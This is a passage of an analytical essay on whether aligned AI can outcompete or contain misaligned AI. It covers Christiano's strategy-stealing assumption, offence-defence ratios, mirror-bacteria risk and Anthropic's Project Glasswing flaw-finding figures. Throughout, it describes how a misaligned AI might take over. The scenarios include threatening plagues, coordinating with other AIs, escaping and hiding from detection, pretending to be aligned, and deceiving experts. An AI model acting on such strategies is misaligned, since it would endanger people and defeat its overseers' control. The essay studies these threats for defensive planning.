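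Taylor acknowledges that real actions depend on circumstances. A plan to buy up the local farmland is no use to someone in the middle of a city. The "actions" in the theorem therefore have to be general ways of turning one's situation into resources, and it isn't clear how anyone could infer such a method from another agent's behaviour and copy it. The theorem also assumes that all the players move at once. If either side could destroy the other by striking first, people would have the same option as the AI, but they couldn't use it if they didn't know the AI existed.

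### Christiano's assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) states the premise that would let Taylor's argument apply to the real world. He assumes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. People need that flexibility because, unlike an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, they don't yet know what they want from the distant future.

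The assumption is most plausible for making money, since an aligned AI can run the same business as a misaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. It also holds for choosing allies, though only for the majority. Anyone can prefer to work with people who share their values, but a majority benefits more because it has more potential allies. Christiano is less sure about politics, because a parliament with obscure rules might favour one set of values, and other groups couldn't copy that advantage without setting up a different parliament.

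He also explains why the future can be treated as a fixed total to be divided. What anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can affect yet, and decisions made now would change the timing of space colonisation by only decades. Unless people cause their own extinction, their choices mainly affect how much weight different preferences get.

Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups, which the table roughly follows.

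| Why copying fails | The failure | How much it worried Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to pursue | Nobody can align powerful AI | The most important failure |
| | Institutions pursue ends of their own | A real problem, but less so than AI alignment |
| | Some values are easier to persuade people of | More than the fragility problems, because it can happen before AI is powerful |
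| | AIs coordinate more easily than people | Probably not a big problem |
| The total isn't fixed | Threats in bargaining | No strong view, but possibly a big deal |
| | Recklessness | Not a big deal |
| People want other things too | Human bodies are fragile | Extreme remedies would work and almost certainly won't be necessary |
| | Manipulating people misdirects their AIs | Potentially a huge liability |
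| | People care about more than long-run influence | Mostly a one-time disadvantage |
| Other | Values drift between generations | About a tenth as much as other kinds of drift |
| | Our civilisation may be one of many simulations | Little |

The last two do little to help a misaligned minority. A 16th-century noble with very specific hopes for the future had no good way to make later generations share them, but Christiano is fairly content for each generation to give way to the next. If many civilisations like ours are simulations, affecting their results might be an important part of our influence, but he sees no particular reason why people would be worse at it than an AI.

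### When some goals are easier to pursue

Strategy stealing depends on being able to align AI. If every very capable AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wants paperclips, but nobody else would gain by copying it. The strategy-stealing argument therefore doesn't answer MIRI, which doubts that anyone will know how to build an aligned superintelligence.

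Even if researchers solve alignment, some people may not use the solution. In his replies to comments, Christiano says people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a failure he thinks probably belonged in the essay. This would do more damage than wasting the resources, since the AI would gain what the people lost.

Misaligned AIs may also find it easier to work together. If their goals are explicit enough to write down, they can agree on a compromise between those goals and pursue it together. People who want to keep their options open can't write down what they want, so they have to set up a way to govern whatever they produce together. Suppose a coalition of AIs has 1% of the world's resources, and working together makes those resources twice as effective as they would be in human hands. The coalition would get 2/(2 + 99), or about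 2%, of the influence. If working together made the resources ten times as effective, it would get about 9%.

A tenfold gain from unity seems high, and people have ways of reducing it. Christiano suggests they could divide the proceeds fairly and argue later about how to use them, hold lotteries to concentrate influence, or let some members vote to overrule certain uses. These methods work best among people who trust each other not to do something terrible if they win. An American and a Chinese project, for example, might be reluctant to enter a lottery together.

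Persuasion can also favor some values over others. It may be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of values. Whoever holds the simple ideology can then recruit in a way that others can't match, and could start with fairly weak AI. A similar problem arises if effective institutions are easier to build around goals that are easy to measure. Christiano thought companies and bureaucracies were still much weaker than people in this respect, because most of a company's power serves its employees and shareholders, and bureaucracies are bad at defending themselves.

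### Threats and reckless bets

Taylor's theorem assumes that the total stays the same whatever anybody does. In reality, one side might be able to destroy everything. In Christiano's example, bloc X holds 99% of the world and bloc Y holds 1%, and Y threatens to destroy the world unless they split it evenly.

Suppose X believes Y will carry out the threat with probability *q* if X refuses. X keeps 50% by giving in, or 99(1 − *q*)% on average by refusing, so giving in is better if *q* is above about 49%. A smaller demand is harder to refuse. If Y wants only a tenth of the world, X should give in when *q* is above about 9%.

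X can't usefully copy this strategy, because it has much more to lose than Y. If both sides would really carry out their threats, Y is risking 1% of the world to get 50%, so its threat is worth making if X has more than a 2% chance of giving in. If X demanded Y's last 1% in the same way, it would be risking 99% to get 100%, and would need to be more than 99% sure that Y would give in.

X could announce that it will never give in. If Y believes this, Y has no reason to make the threat. But the announcement doesn't help against a Y that would carry out the threat anyway. It's safer to make sure that nobody with 1% of the world's resources can destroy the world, though preventing this may take far more than 1% of the world's effort.

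Similarly, as Finnveden points out, small groups have less reason than large ones to avoid raising the risk of extinction, although they benefit as much as anyone when large groups avoid doing so. For example, a shortcut might add one percentage point to its user's share of the world but have a 10% chance of destroying everything. Taking it would raise the expected share of somebody with 1% to 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8%, but lower the expected share of somebody with 99% to 0.9 × 100%, or 90%.

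Christiano doesn't worry much about recklessness because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety and decision theory, replied that people who want everyone dead should then be on the list, and Christiano agreed that they have an advantage. This is a concern for the balance-of-power goal, because an AI that wants humanity gone would have the same advantage.

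### What people want besides influence

Because people want to stay alive, an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on, and the same threats wouldn't work against it. This asymmetry could sometimes favour people, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure such as power stations and chip factories. But people who have not yet decided what they want must survive to decide. Christiano mentions the extreme option of putting some people in cold storage and reviving them later. He thinks this would work, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that needed it.

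Attackers can also influence an aligned AI through the person it serves. If it is designed to do whatever Paul wants, somebody who changes what Paul wants also changes what the AI does. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only in tightly controlled conditions, but few people would accept that. Buterin's proposal to give everyone a loyal AI on their own device is partly meant to avoid such isolation.

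People also spend most of their resources on the present. Suppose a misaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to influencing the future, while people have 99% and devote a tenth of that, or 9.9% of the total. The AI then has 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence over the future rather than 1%.

This advantage could combine with easier coordination. If the AI's resources were also ten times as effective, its share would be 10/(10 + 9.9), or about 50%. The tenfold figures are illustrative, but they show how a few of the failures that each looked manageable could together cancel a 99-to-1 lead.

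Christiano describes the savings advantage as one-time. That is right if people set aside their tenth at the start and it then grows as fast as the AI's resources. But the advantage keeps growing if people continue to consume a larger share of their income than the AI does. If each side could increase its resources by 10% a year, but people consumed half of the growth while the AI reinvested everything, an AI that started with 1% of the resources would catch up in about 99 years. If advanced AI let resources double every year and people still consumed half of the growth, it would catch up in about 16.

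*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) derives a similar result for a world in which AIs hold the resources and people live on what the AIs give them. If all the AIs care about people equally, there is an equilibrium in which each gives the same fraction and everybody's share stays constant. But an AI that cares too little to give anything reinvests all its income and grows faster than the ones that give. With even one such AI, the share going to people can't stay above a certain threshold forever.

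Christiano suggests that a majority could recover the difference, for instance by taxing savers. This might work on a law-abiding AI company, but a government that could tax an escaped AI could probably also shut it down.

People also have preferences about how they gain resources. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, gives the example of an AI that will lie, cheat and steal, competing with one that won't. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, and people who copied it would bring about what they were trying to avoid. He adds that agents who reflect less may move faster, even when they make mistakes by their own standards.

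### Can people use a strategy they don't understand?

Wei Dai's main objection to Christiano's essay was that an aligned AI that defers to its users even when they are wrong will lose to an opponent that exploits their mistakes. Christiano hoped to build AI that is *corrigible*, which roughly means that people can correct it and stay in control, and that serves its users' short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own. A misaligned AI might plan decades ahead, and users might fail to match a complicated or subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

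He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may see that your opponent is getting better positions, but you can't do anything about it unless you hand every decision to an AI of your own that simply tries to win, and then you are no longer choosing the moves.

Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than instructions such as "Start a car company". These are also the preferences people would have after careful reflection, so an AI could gather a resource whose value its user hadn't yet noticed. The AI could search for plans that are useful for many long-term goals, as the misaligned AI does, without having to watch that AI and copy its moves. It could ask the user later what to do with what it gained.

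Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of short-term preferences when he argued that his AI would be safe, and a broad one when he argued that it could compete. In earlier writing, Christiano had described AIs that help people with tasks like arranging an appointment or fixing a bug. Christiano answered that those were components for training and that the AI people finally deployed would be much more capable, but the two didn't reach agreement.

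Christiano's answer explains how an aligned AI could keep up, but it requires people to trust that AI a great deal. The AI would accumulate money and power through plans its owners couldn't follow, on the promise that the owners would control the results. A misaligned AI pretending to be aligned would do much the same. So the more freedom people give their AIs to compete, the harder it is to check that the AIs are still aligned. Barak prefers systems that follow clear instructions, which are easier to check, but Wei Dai's objection applies more strongly to them.

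### Stopping a minority without copying it

Christiano ends by remarking that a large majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Barak relies on this much more than on strategy stealing. He wants aligned systems to find and contain a runaway AI, and it wouldn't matter to him if the runaway was better at business.

Besides detecting a misaligned AI in time, people have to agree on what to do about it. Taylor's 99 groups could each pursue their own interests without talking to each other. If they have to stop somebody, each may prefer to leave that to another group, and if their governments are rivals, some may hope to use the misaligned AI against the rest. A majority's power to stop a minority therefore depends on its ability to act together.

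Carlsmith examines what this might require over the very long term and distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons and so can gain from an agreement. The second arises if an AI has what he calls "locust-like" values and wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would agree to avoid such waste, but the locust-like AI has no reason to, because consuming the galaxy is what it wants.

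Carlsmith says he doesn't know whether burning resources would give locusts an edge. Some people have told him confidently that war in space favours the defender, in which case a peaceful civilisation could keep what it had. If defenders don't have that advantage, everyone else would have to stop locusts from being created, or at least from becoming strong. That might require limits on reproduction, technological progress, space colonisation and military power. He finds such control frightening, since it could become totalitarian or end growth and discovery, but thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of it.

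This makes the balance-of-power goal look more like prevention. If some kinds of AI have a lasting competitive advantage, the majority has to use its lead to keep them from growing while they are still weak, because just staying ahead of them and letting them compete isn't enough.

### A share of influence is not a guarantee of survival

Christiano concedes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but he thinks it is close enough to the truth that people can act on it and then study the exceptions. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false in important ways. Wei Dai suggested treating it as a goal to work towards. That seems the most useful reading, because people can address several of the failures by making alignment take fewer resources, saving more, and setting up ways of sharing power before they need them.

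It is reasonable to assume by default that a group's share of influence will match its share of resources. If two groups have equal resources, equally good AI and no special weaknesses, there is no obvious reason to expect one to gain more influence than the other. But most of the known exceptions favour the misaligned side, so aligned systems with 99% of the resources would probably gain somewhat less than 99% of the influence.

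The 99% share is also an assumption in the argument. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He usually worried about futures in which people failed to solve alignment and deployed misaligned AIs anyway, and he expected those AIs to end up with most of the resources.

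Even where the argument works perfectly, it is only about average shares. Under Taylor's theorem, an AI certain to get 1% of the universe counts the same as one with a 1% chance of getting all of it, although in the second case people might lose everything.

People could end up with 99% of the influence over distant galaxies after a plague killed most people on Earth. That might count as a success for somebody who cares mainly about the very long run, which is the subject of Christiano's essay. Barak wants aligned systems to keep people safe in the meantime. For that, the defenders must have enough resources to block whatever attack might be chosen by whoever holds the other 1% of resources, even if each side gains influence in proportion to what it has.

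## How much defence does it take to stop one attacker?

Security researchers call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. They first used the concept to explain wars over territory. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that countries feel more threatened, and are more tempted to strike first, when attacking is easy. Other researchers have since applied the idea to computer security, biological weapons and AI. The offence-defence ratio *k*, which helps determine what share of misaligned AI is tolerable, is one version of this balance.

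### What the ratio measures

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Since *k* is the amount of defence needed to offset one unit of attack, it is the inverse of this ratio, or one-third in this case, and a lower *k* is better for the defender.

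Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a single number like this can rest on two hidden assumptions. One is that the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more, so that if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million. The other is that an attack either fully succeeds or fails. They prefer to ask how much an attacker must spend against a given defence to expect a chosen level of success.

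The answer depends on the attacker's goal, how the two sides fight and who they are, so AI has no single offence-defence balance. The *k* for stealing a company's files may be very different from the *k* for killing most of humanity, and the second also depends on what "most" means.

### Why the ratio changes with scale

A wall along half of a country's border is worth much less than half as much as a wall along all of it, because an invader can go round. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. The line didn't cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German invasion took advantage of the gap. If France and Germany had both had twice the resources, France might have done notably better.

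They also give a simple model of an invasion, in which a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker masses its army at as few points as possible, but loses two units for every defending unit it meets. The table shows what happens if the two armies are always the same size.

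| Size of each army | Attacking force that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

The border has ten crossing points, so when the armies are small, the defender has only a tenth of a unit at the point where the attacker strikes with its whole force. Slightly larger armies help the attacker, who can break through in more places. But there are only ten places to attack, and as the armies keep growing, the defender eventually holds all of them strongly enough to stop an attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in a model of two sides searching a program for flaws.

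AI will in effect let both attackers and defenders deploy more of everything. If this pattern holds, the most dangerous period is somewhere in the middle, when attackers have enough AI to find gaps in the defences and defenders don't yet have enough to fill them.

The pattern requires that there are a limited number of places to attack and that the defender has the advantage wherever both sides are at full strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, but think defence against drone swarms might. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that some uses of AI may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. For example, a very good program for predicting protein shapes may still not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody developed with a weaker program.

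Biology could favour either the attacker or the defender. There is practically no limit to the number of possible germs, so a defender who prepares a separate vaccine for each will always leave gaps. But germs reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food and touch. A defence that blocks one of these routes works against every germ that uses it, and its cost doesn't rise with the number of germs the attacker designs.

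### The attacker chooses where to fight

In the simple model of the tolerable share, aligned systems spend a fraction *s* of their capability on defence and face only one kind of attack. Suppose instead there are several domains, each with its own ratio (*k*₁, *k*₂ and so on). A misaligned side with a share *m* of the world's AI capability can put all of that capability into any one domain.

If defences take too long to build once an attack has begun, the defenders need *k*₁*m* units in the first domain, *k*₂*m* in the second, and so on through the list, even though the attacker may use only one. The relevant *k* is then the sum of all the ratios, and the tolerable share becomes

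*m** = *s* / (*s* + *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ).

This example has three domains, with invented ratios of 1 for breaking into computers, 5 for drones and 24 for biology. The ratios average 10 and sum to 30. As before, the aligned side spends a tenth of its capability on defence.

| What the two sides do | Relevant *k* | Tolerable share *m** |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker spreads its effort evenly | 10 | about 1% |
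| Attacker concentrates, and defenders can move everything to meet it | 24 | about 0.41% |
| Attacker concentrates, and defences must already be in place | 30 | about 0.33% |

Attackers with 0.5% of the world's AI capability could win, even though the average alone would imply that the world could tolerate a misaligned share of 1%. Holding them off in biology alone would take 12% of the world's AI capability, and the defenders have about 10% for all areas combined.

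The true figure probably lies between the last two rows. A data centre can switch from looking for software flaws to designing vaccines within hours, but nobody can build air filters and vaccine factories that quickly. The sum also overstates the defence needed if one defence works in several domains, as monitoring does when it catches a runaway AI before the AI has chosen a weapon.

Under the model, defensive effort helps most in the worst domain. Halving the biological ratio from 24 to 12 would raise the tolerable share from 0.33% to 0.55%, while halving the ratio for computers would hardly change it. This assumes defenders know which domain is worst, which may be hard to tell before anyone has attacked.

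A forum study of AI attack and defence makes a similar point, called the "single domain theorem". If attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails. The study uses it to argue against the "Swiss cheese" approach, which combines many imperfect defences in the hope that their holes won't line up. Extra defences help only if the attacker has to get through all of them. In the model, if *k* is infinite in any one domain, the tolerable share is zero, however safe the other domains are.

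The theorem is true almost by definition, but it is hard to know whether any domain is enough by itself, and whether attackers can win there. Even an attack in one domain usually takes many steps, such as raising money, finding helpers and getting equipment without anyone noticing. Although the attacker needs only one weapon that works, defenders can stop an attack by interrupting any one of its steps. If an attack has five steps and defenders have an even chance of stopping each, it succeeds about 3% of the time.

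*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layers like these, where an attacker has to get through a series of defences before anyone detects it. It finds that small changes in the relative speed of the two sides make a large difference to how many attacks the defenders can withstand. As an invented example, suppose there are twenty layers, and at each one the attacker is as likely to trigger a response as to get through. About one attack in a million succeeds, so a thousand attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a breach. If attackers learn to get through each layer twice as fast, their chance of passing it rises from one-half to two-thirds. A thousand attacks then have a 26% chance of producing a breach, and the defenders need about fourteen more layers to bring that back down to 0.1%.

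Defenders can slow an attack somewhat, though, by requiring human approval for risky actions or limiting how fast anyone can transfer data. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

New technology can also add domains. Aaron Scher, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argued this in a comment on Barak's essay. He expects superintelligent AIs to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. If misaligned superintelligences exist, each of those lethal technologies is a separate way for humanity to lose, and the aligned AIs need a defence against every one in time.

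If there were ten such technologies, and the defenders had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, they would have about a 60% chance of coping with all ten. To raise that to 90%, they would need about a 99% chance with each. Scher thinks this puts a heavy burden of proof on optimists, though he invited people to tell him if he had made it too heavy.

He may have, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. A side strong enough to handle nine lethal technologies is probably better than average at handling a tenth, and it might also find the attackers before they develop any. But the argument does show that Barak's defenders have to be ready even for technologies nobody has thought of yet.

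### Defenders have to obey the law

A misaligned AI can hack into data centres, steal from bank accounts and pay people to work for it, regardless of the law. An aligned system that works for a company or government has to consider the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. LeCun compared good AIs to the police, but the forum study suggests the law might not let a good AI stop a bad one.

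What a defensive AI may do depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' servers but has few rights on anyone else's. Police have wider powers, but only in their own country and only after someone has broken the law, so they might be unable to stop an AI that gained power through lawful persuasion. An army can act abroad but risks starting a war. An intelligence service runs much the same risk if another country discovers what it is doing.

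The defence needed also depends on whether the AI's owner cooperates. A company whose model has escaped will probably welcome help shutting it down. An owner who doesn't believe the model is dangerous, or who wants it to take over, will refuse, so defenders will need the legal power to overrule the owner.

In the model, these restrictions reduce the share of capability that defenders can use. If the law kept them from using half of that share, *s* would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the tolerable share in the three-domain example would fall from about 0.33% to 0.17%.

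Obeying the law has advantages as well. Aligned systems can buy hardware openly and the authorities will cooperate with them, while a fugitive system has to hide. Governments can also change the law, and probably would after a serious attack. Changing it beforehand is harder, because most voters wouldn't yet see the need and an AI with emergency powers is itself a danger.

### Biology as the main test

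Biology is probably the hardest domain for the goal of keeping aligned systems stronger, because germs make copies of themselves. An attacker only has to cause the first infections, while the defenders may have to protect billions of people.

According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND concluded in 2025 that biology currently favours the attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that reaches the same conclusion and suggests that AI may increase the attacker's advantage. The report also warns that AI research meant for defence can help attackers. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) write in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that the same technology that could enable more sophisticated weapons could also improve detection and crisis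 response.

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who agrees that attack and defence are unequal in biology but says future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence.

This is enough to show that attackers have an advantage, but not how large it is, since *k* could be 2 or 200. If a tenth of aligned capability goes to defence, defenders could withstand a misaligned share of nearly 5% if *k* is 2, but only 0.05% if it is 200.

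There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This gives some support to Barak's suspicion that a lack of intelligence isn't attackers' main obstacle, since people can fail to carry out a procedure even after a chatbot has explained it.

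The trial's result is reassuring about amateurs with chatbots in 2025, but it is weak evidence about *k* for a misaligned superintelligence, which would itself be an expert. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. With 153 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect. Most importantly, a misaligned AI wouldn't have to rely on beginners, because it could hire or deceive experienced biologists, or perhaps operate automated equipment itself.

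### Cleaner air, faster tests and stronger immunity

In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin estimates that ordinary protective measures could cut transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He attributes a factor of 4 to better air, 3 to infected people learning at once that they need to stay away from others, and 1.5 to even a crude boost to the immune defences of the lungs and airways. Multiplied together, these give 18. He says a reduction of this size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, "even measles".

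Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If protective measures push the number below 1, each outbreak dies out. The usual estimates for measles are 12 to 18, among the highest for any disease.

| Cut in transmission | Measles, starting from 12 | Measles, starting from 18 |
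|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18 times | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20 times | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds at the top of his range but not at the bottom. After a tenfold cut, measles would still spread through a population with no immunity. An 18-fold cut would put the most contagious version on the borderline between spreading and dying out.

His figures also seem to assume that everybody adopts every measure. If each measure reached only four-fifths of the encounters in which infection could spread, better air would leave 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40%, of the original transmission, a cut of 2.5 times rather than 4. If the other two measures fell short in the same way, the combined cut would be only about 7 times, and measles would keep spreading, with a reproduction number between about 1.6 and 2.5. A cut of 7 times would still be more than enough to stop a virus like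 the original strain of COVID-19, which had a reproduction number of around 3.

The measures would be useful even against an attacker who released germs in many cities at once. Each person infected in the original release leads to about two cases, including their own, if the reproduction number is 0.5, and about ten if it is 0.9. Either way, the attacker has to infect many people directly to cause many cases, and so loses the main advantage of using a germ. An attacker who knew about the filters might choose a disease that spreads in some other way, but the defenders would at least have fewer routes of transmission to block.

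Buterin accepts that an all-out biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. He also says his argument leaves out mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life. He doubts that either would give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and thinks it is easier to see how to defend against them symmetrically. His view of mirror life is hard to reconcile with what biologists have said about it.

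### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth consistently uses one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium.

Nobody can make mirror bacteria today. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* reports that Kate Adamala and her co-authors, who wrote a long technical assessment of the risks, thought making them would take at least another decade. They concluded that scientists shouldn't try to make them. Many of the researchers who looked into the danger doubted it at first.

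Plants are a large part of the problem because crops and forests might die even if doctors kept patients alive. In The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, the plant scientist Jonathan Jones says plants' immune receptors would most likely not detect mirror bacteria. He expects that the bacteria could find somewhere to grow among the great variety of plants, and that people probably couldn't reverse even a very small amount of infection.

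Possible countermeasures to mirror bacteria include antibiotics, vaccines, physical barriers and mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. But some people who work on the problem think that once mirror bacteria were established in the wild, the best realistic outcome might be that part of humanity survived. They would much rather keep anyone from making the bacteria. They have a good chance of persuading others, because mirror bacteria would have few practical uses and hardly anybody stands to lose money if the research stops. It would be much harder to persuade people to give up superintelligence.

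The forecast of a decade also assumes that research continues at its recent pace. If Scher is right that superintelligent AIs could make a century of progress in five years, they could make a decade of progress in six months.

### The exchange between Barak and Greenblatt

In the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that about 50 biology experts who wanted to do as much damage as possible could in principle make mirror bacteria if nobody stopped them. He thought the bacteria would most likely kill most people, with a substantial chance of killing more than 95%. He later explained that he was assuming the experts had perhaps ten years and plenty of money, and that superhuman AI might need less time.

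Barak's example of 5,000 defending experts against 50 attackers was his answer to this, and he thought the defenders would have a good chance.

Greenblatt agreed with Barak that the attackers' advantage is finite, but suggested that even 5,000 experts might not be enough to keep more than 30% of people from dying. If so, the ratio could be well over 100. He thought mirror antibiotics could be mass-produced and would keep many people alive, but wouldn't save most large plants. Barak had also pointed out that a government could impose lockdowns and gas masks in an emergency, but Greenblatt replied that these wouldn't help much against mirror bacteria and might make things worse.

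Another commenter disagreed with Greenblatt, expecting that mirror bacteria would be too hard for 50 experts to make and that people would eventually find ways to counteract them. But the commenter agreed that there were probably easier and less well-understood ways to cause a similar disaster. Barak said more than once that he isn't a biologist, and nobody in the exchange offered more than an informed guess.

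Greenblatt is less pessimistic overall than these figures suggest. He thinks people might be able to win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than they are. He also expects the attacker's advantage to be largest at some intermediate stage of technological development, and thinks defence may not be at a great disadvantage once technology is very advanced. But the defences might be unpleasant, and he mentions the possibility of everybody living inside the equivalent of a maximum-security laboratory.

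He added that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop a group from making mirror bacteria, if they tried. This is probably the best point in Barak's favour. A *k* of more than 100 describes the effort needed once the bacteria are loose, and stopping the project before then might take much less. Barak's plan therefore depends heavily on detection when the threat is mirror bacteria, and a misaligned AI would presumably be better at hiding than 50 biologists.

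### How much destruction is enough?

Barak and Greenblatt disagree about whether killing 99% of people is ten times as hard as killing 90%, or only twice as hard. Killing either share would be a catastrophe, but the answer affects whether an attacker with a small share of the world's resources could take over.

Greenblatt pointed out that an AI doesn't have to kill everybody to win. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of what its opponents have. It then holds about two-thirds of what is left and can outgrow the survivors. More generally, an attacker that starts with a share *m* of all resources ends up with more than its opponents if it destroys over 1 − *m*/(1 − *m*) of theirs. That is about 90% for an attacker that starts with 9%, and about 99% for one that starts with 1%.

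Suppose *k* is 100 for an attack meant to destroy 90%. Barak guessed that destroying 99% would take ten times as much effort. If so, defenders need only a tenth as much defence to prevent it, so *k* is 10 and the tolerable share is about 1%. Greenblatt guessed that it would take only twice as much effort, which would make *k* 50 and the tolerable share about 0.2%. An attacker with 1% of the world's AI capability would be roughly at the limit of what the defenders could withstand under Barak's guess, and far beyond it under Greenblatt's.

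This wrongly treats the deaths of people as the same thing as the loss of their side's strength. Aligned AIs might keep running and fighting after a plague, at least until the power stations failed. The attacker might depend on the same power stations, and on human workers to run them. If so, it would have good reason not to kill those workers until it had robots to replace them.

If the aim is to keep people alive, and not only to stop a takeover, the dispute about 99% hardly matters. Defenders then have to prevent an attack that kills 90% of people, or 30%, so the relevant *k* is the one for that attack. If that *k* is 100, defenders can tolerate a misaligned share of only about 0.1%, whichever of the two men is right about the rest of the curve.

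## Can defenders use a lead before attackers catch up?

The model of the tolerable share compares how much each side can do but leaves out how long it takes. Barak expects the aligned side to discover dangerous technologies first, which helps only if it finishes its preparations before attackers make the same discoveries. The interval between defenders gaining a capability and attackers gaining it is the *lead time*. Within that time, defenders have to find each weakness, build protection against it and install the protection wherever it's needed. If these steps take *f*, *b* and *i* months, a lead of *L* months is long enough only if

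*f* + *b* + *i* ≤ *L*.

A more capable AI shortens *f*, and probably *b*. It shortens *i* less, because *i* may depend on when a hospital can do without its computers for an afternoon.

Computer security is the best available test, because in 2026 one company deliberately gave defenders a head start and published figures on how they used it.

### Project Glasswing

In early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. All of them were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems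 and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

An update under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the results as of 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

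| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| High or critical, by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%.

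The low number of patches makes patching look slower than it was. Developers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them, but it accepted that the number partly reflected "a genuine problem".

### Why finding flaws is the easy part

Anthropic says progress in security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the software's maintainers. These maintainers are often volunteers, and they already receive many worthless reports written with AI. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly.

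A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Most of the reported flaws were still open, so the average presumably leaves out the slowest ones. It also excludes the time users take to install the patch.

Fixing flaws goes much faster when one organisation controls most of the steps. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies fixing their own code. Much of the delay therefore comes from strangers having to coordinate, since AI can write the report and the patch but can't make anyone install the patch.

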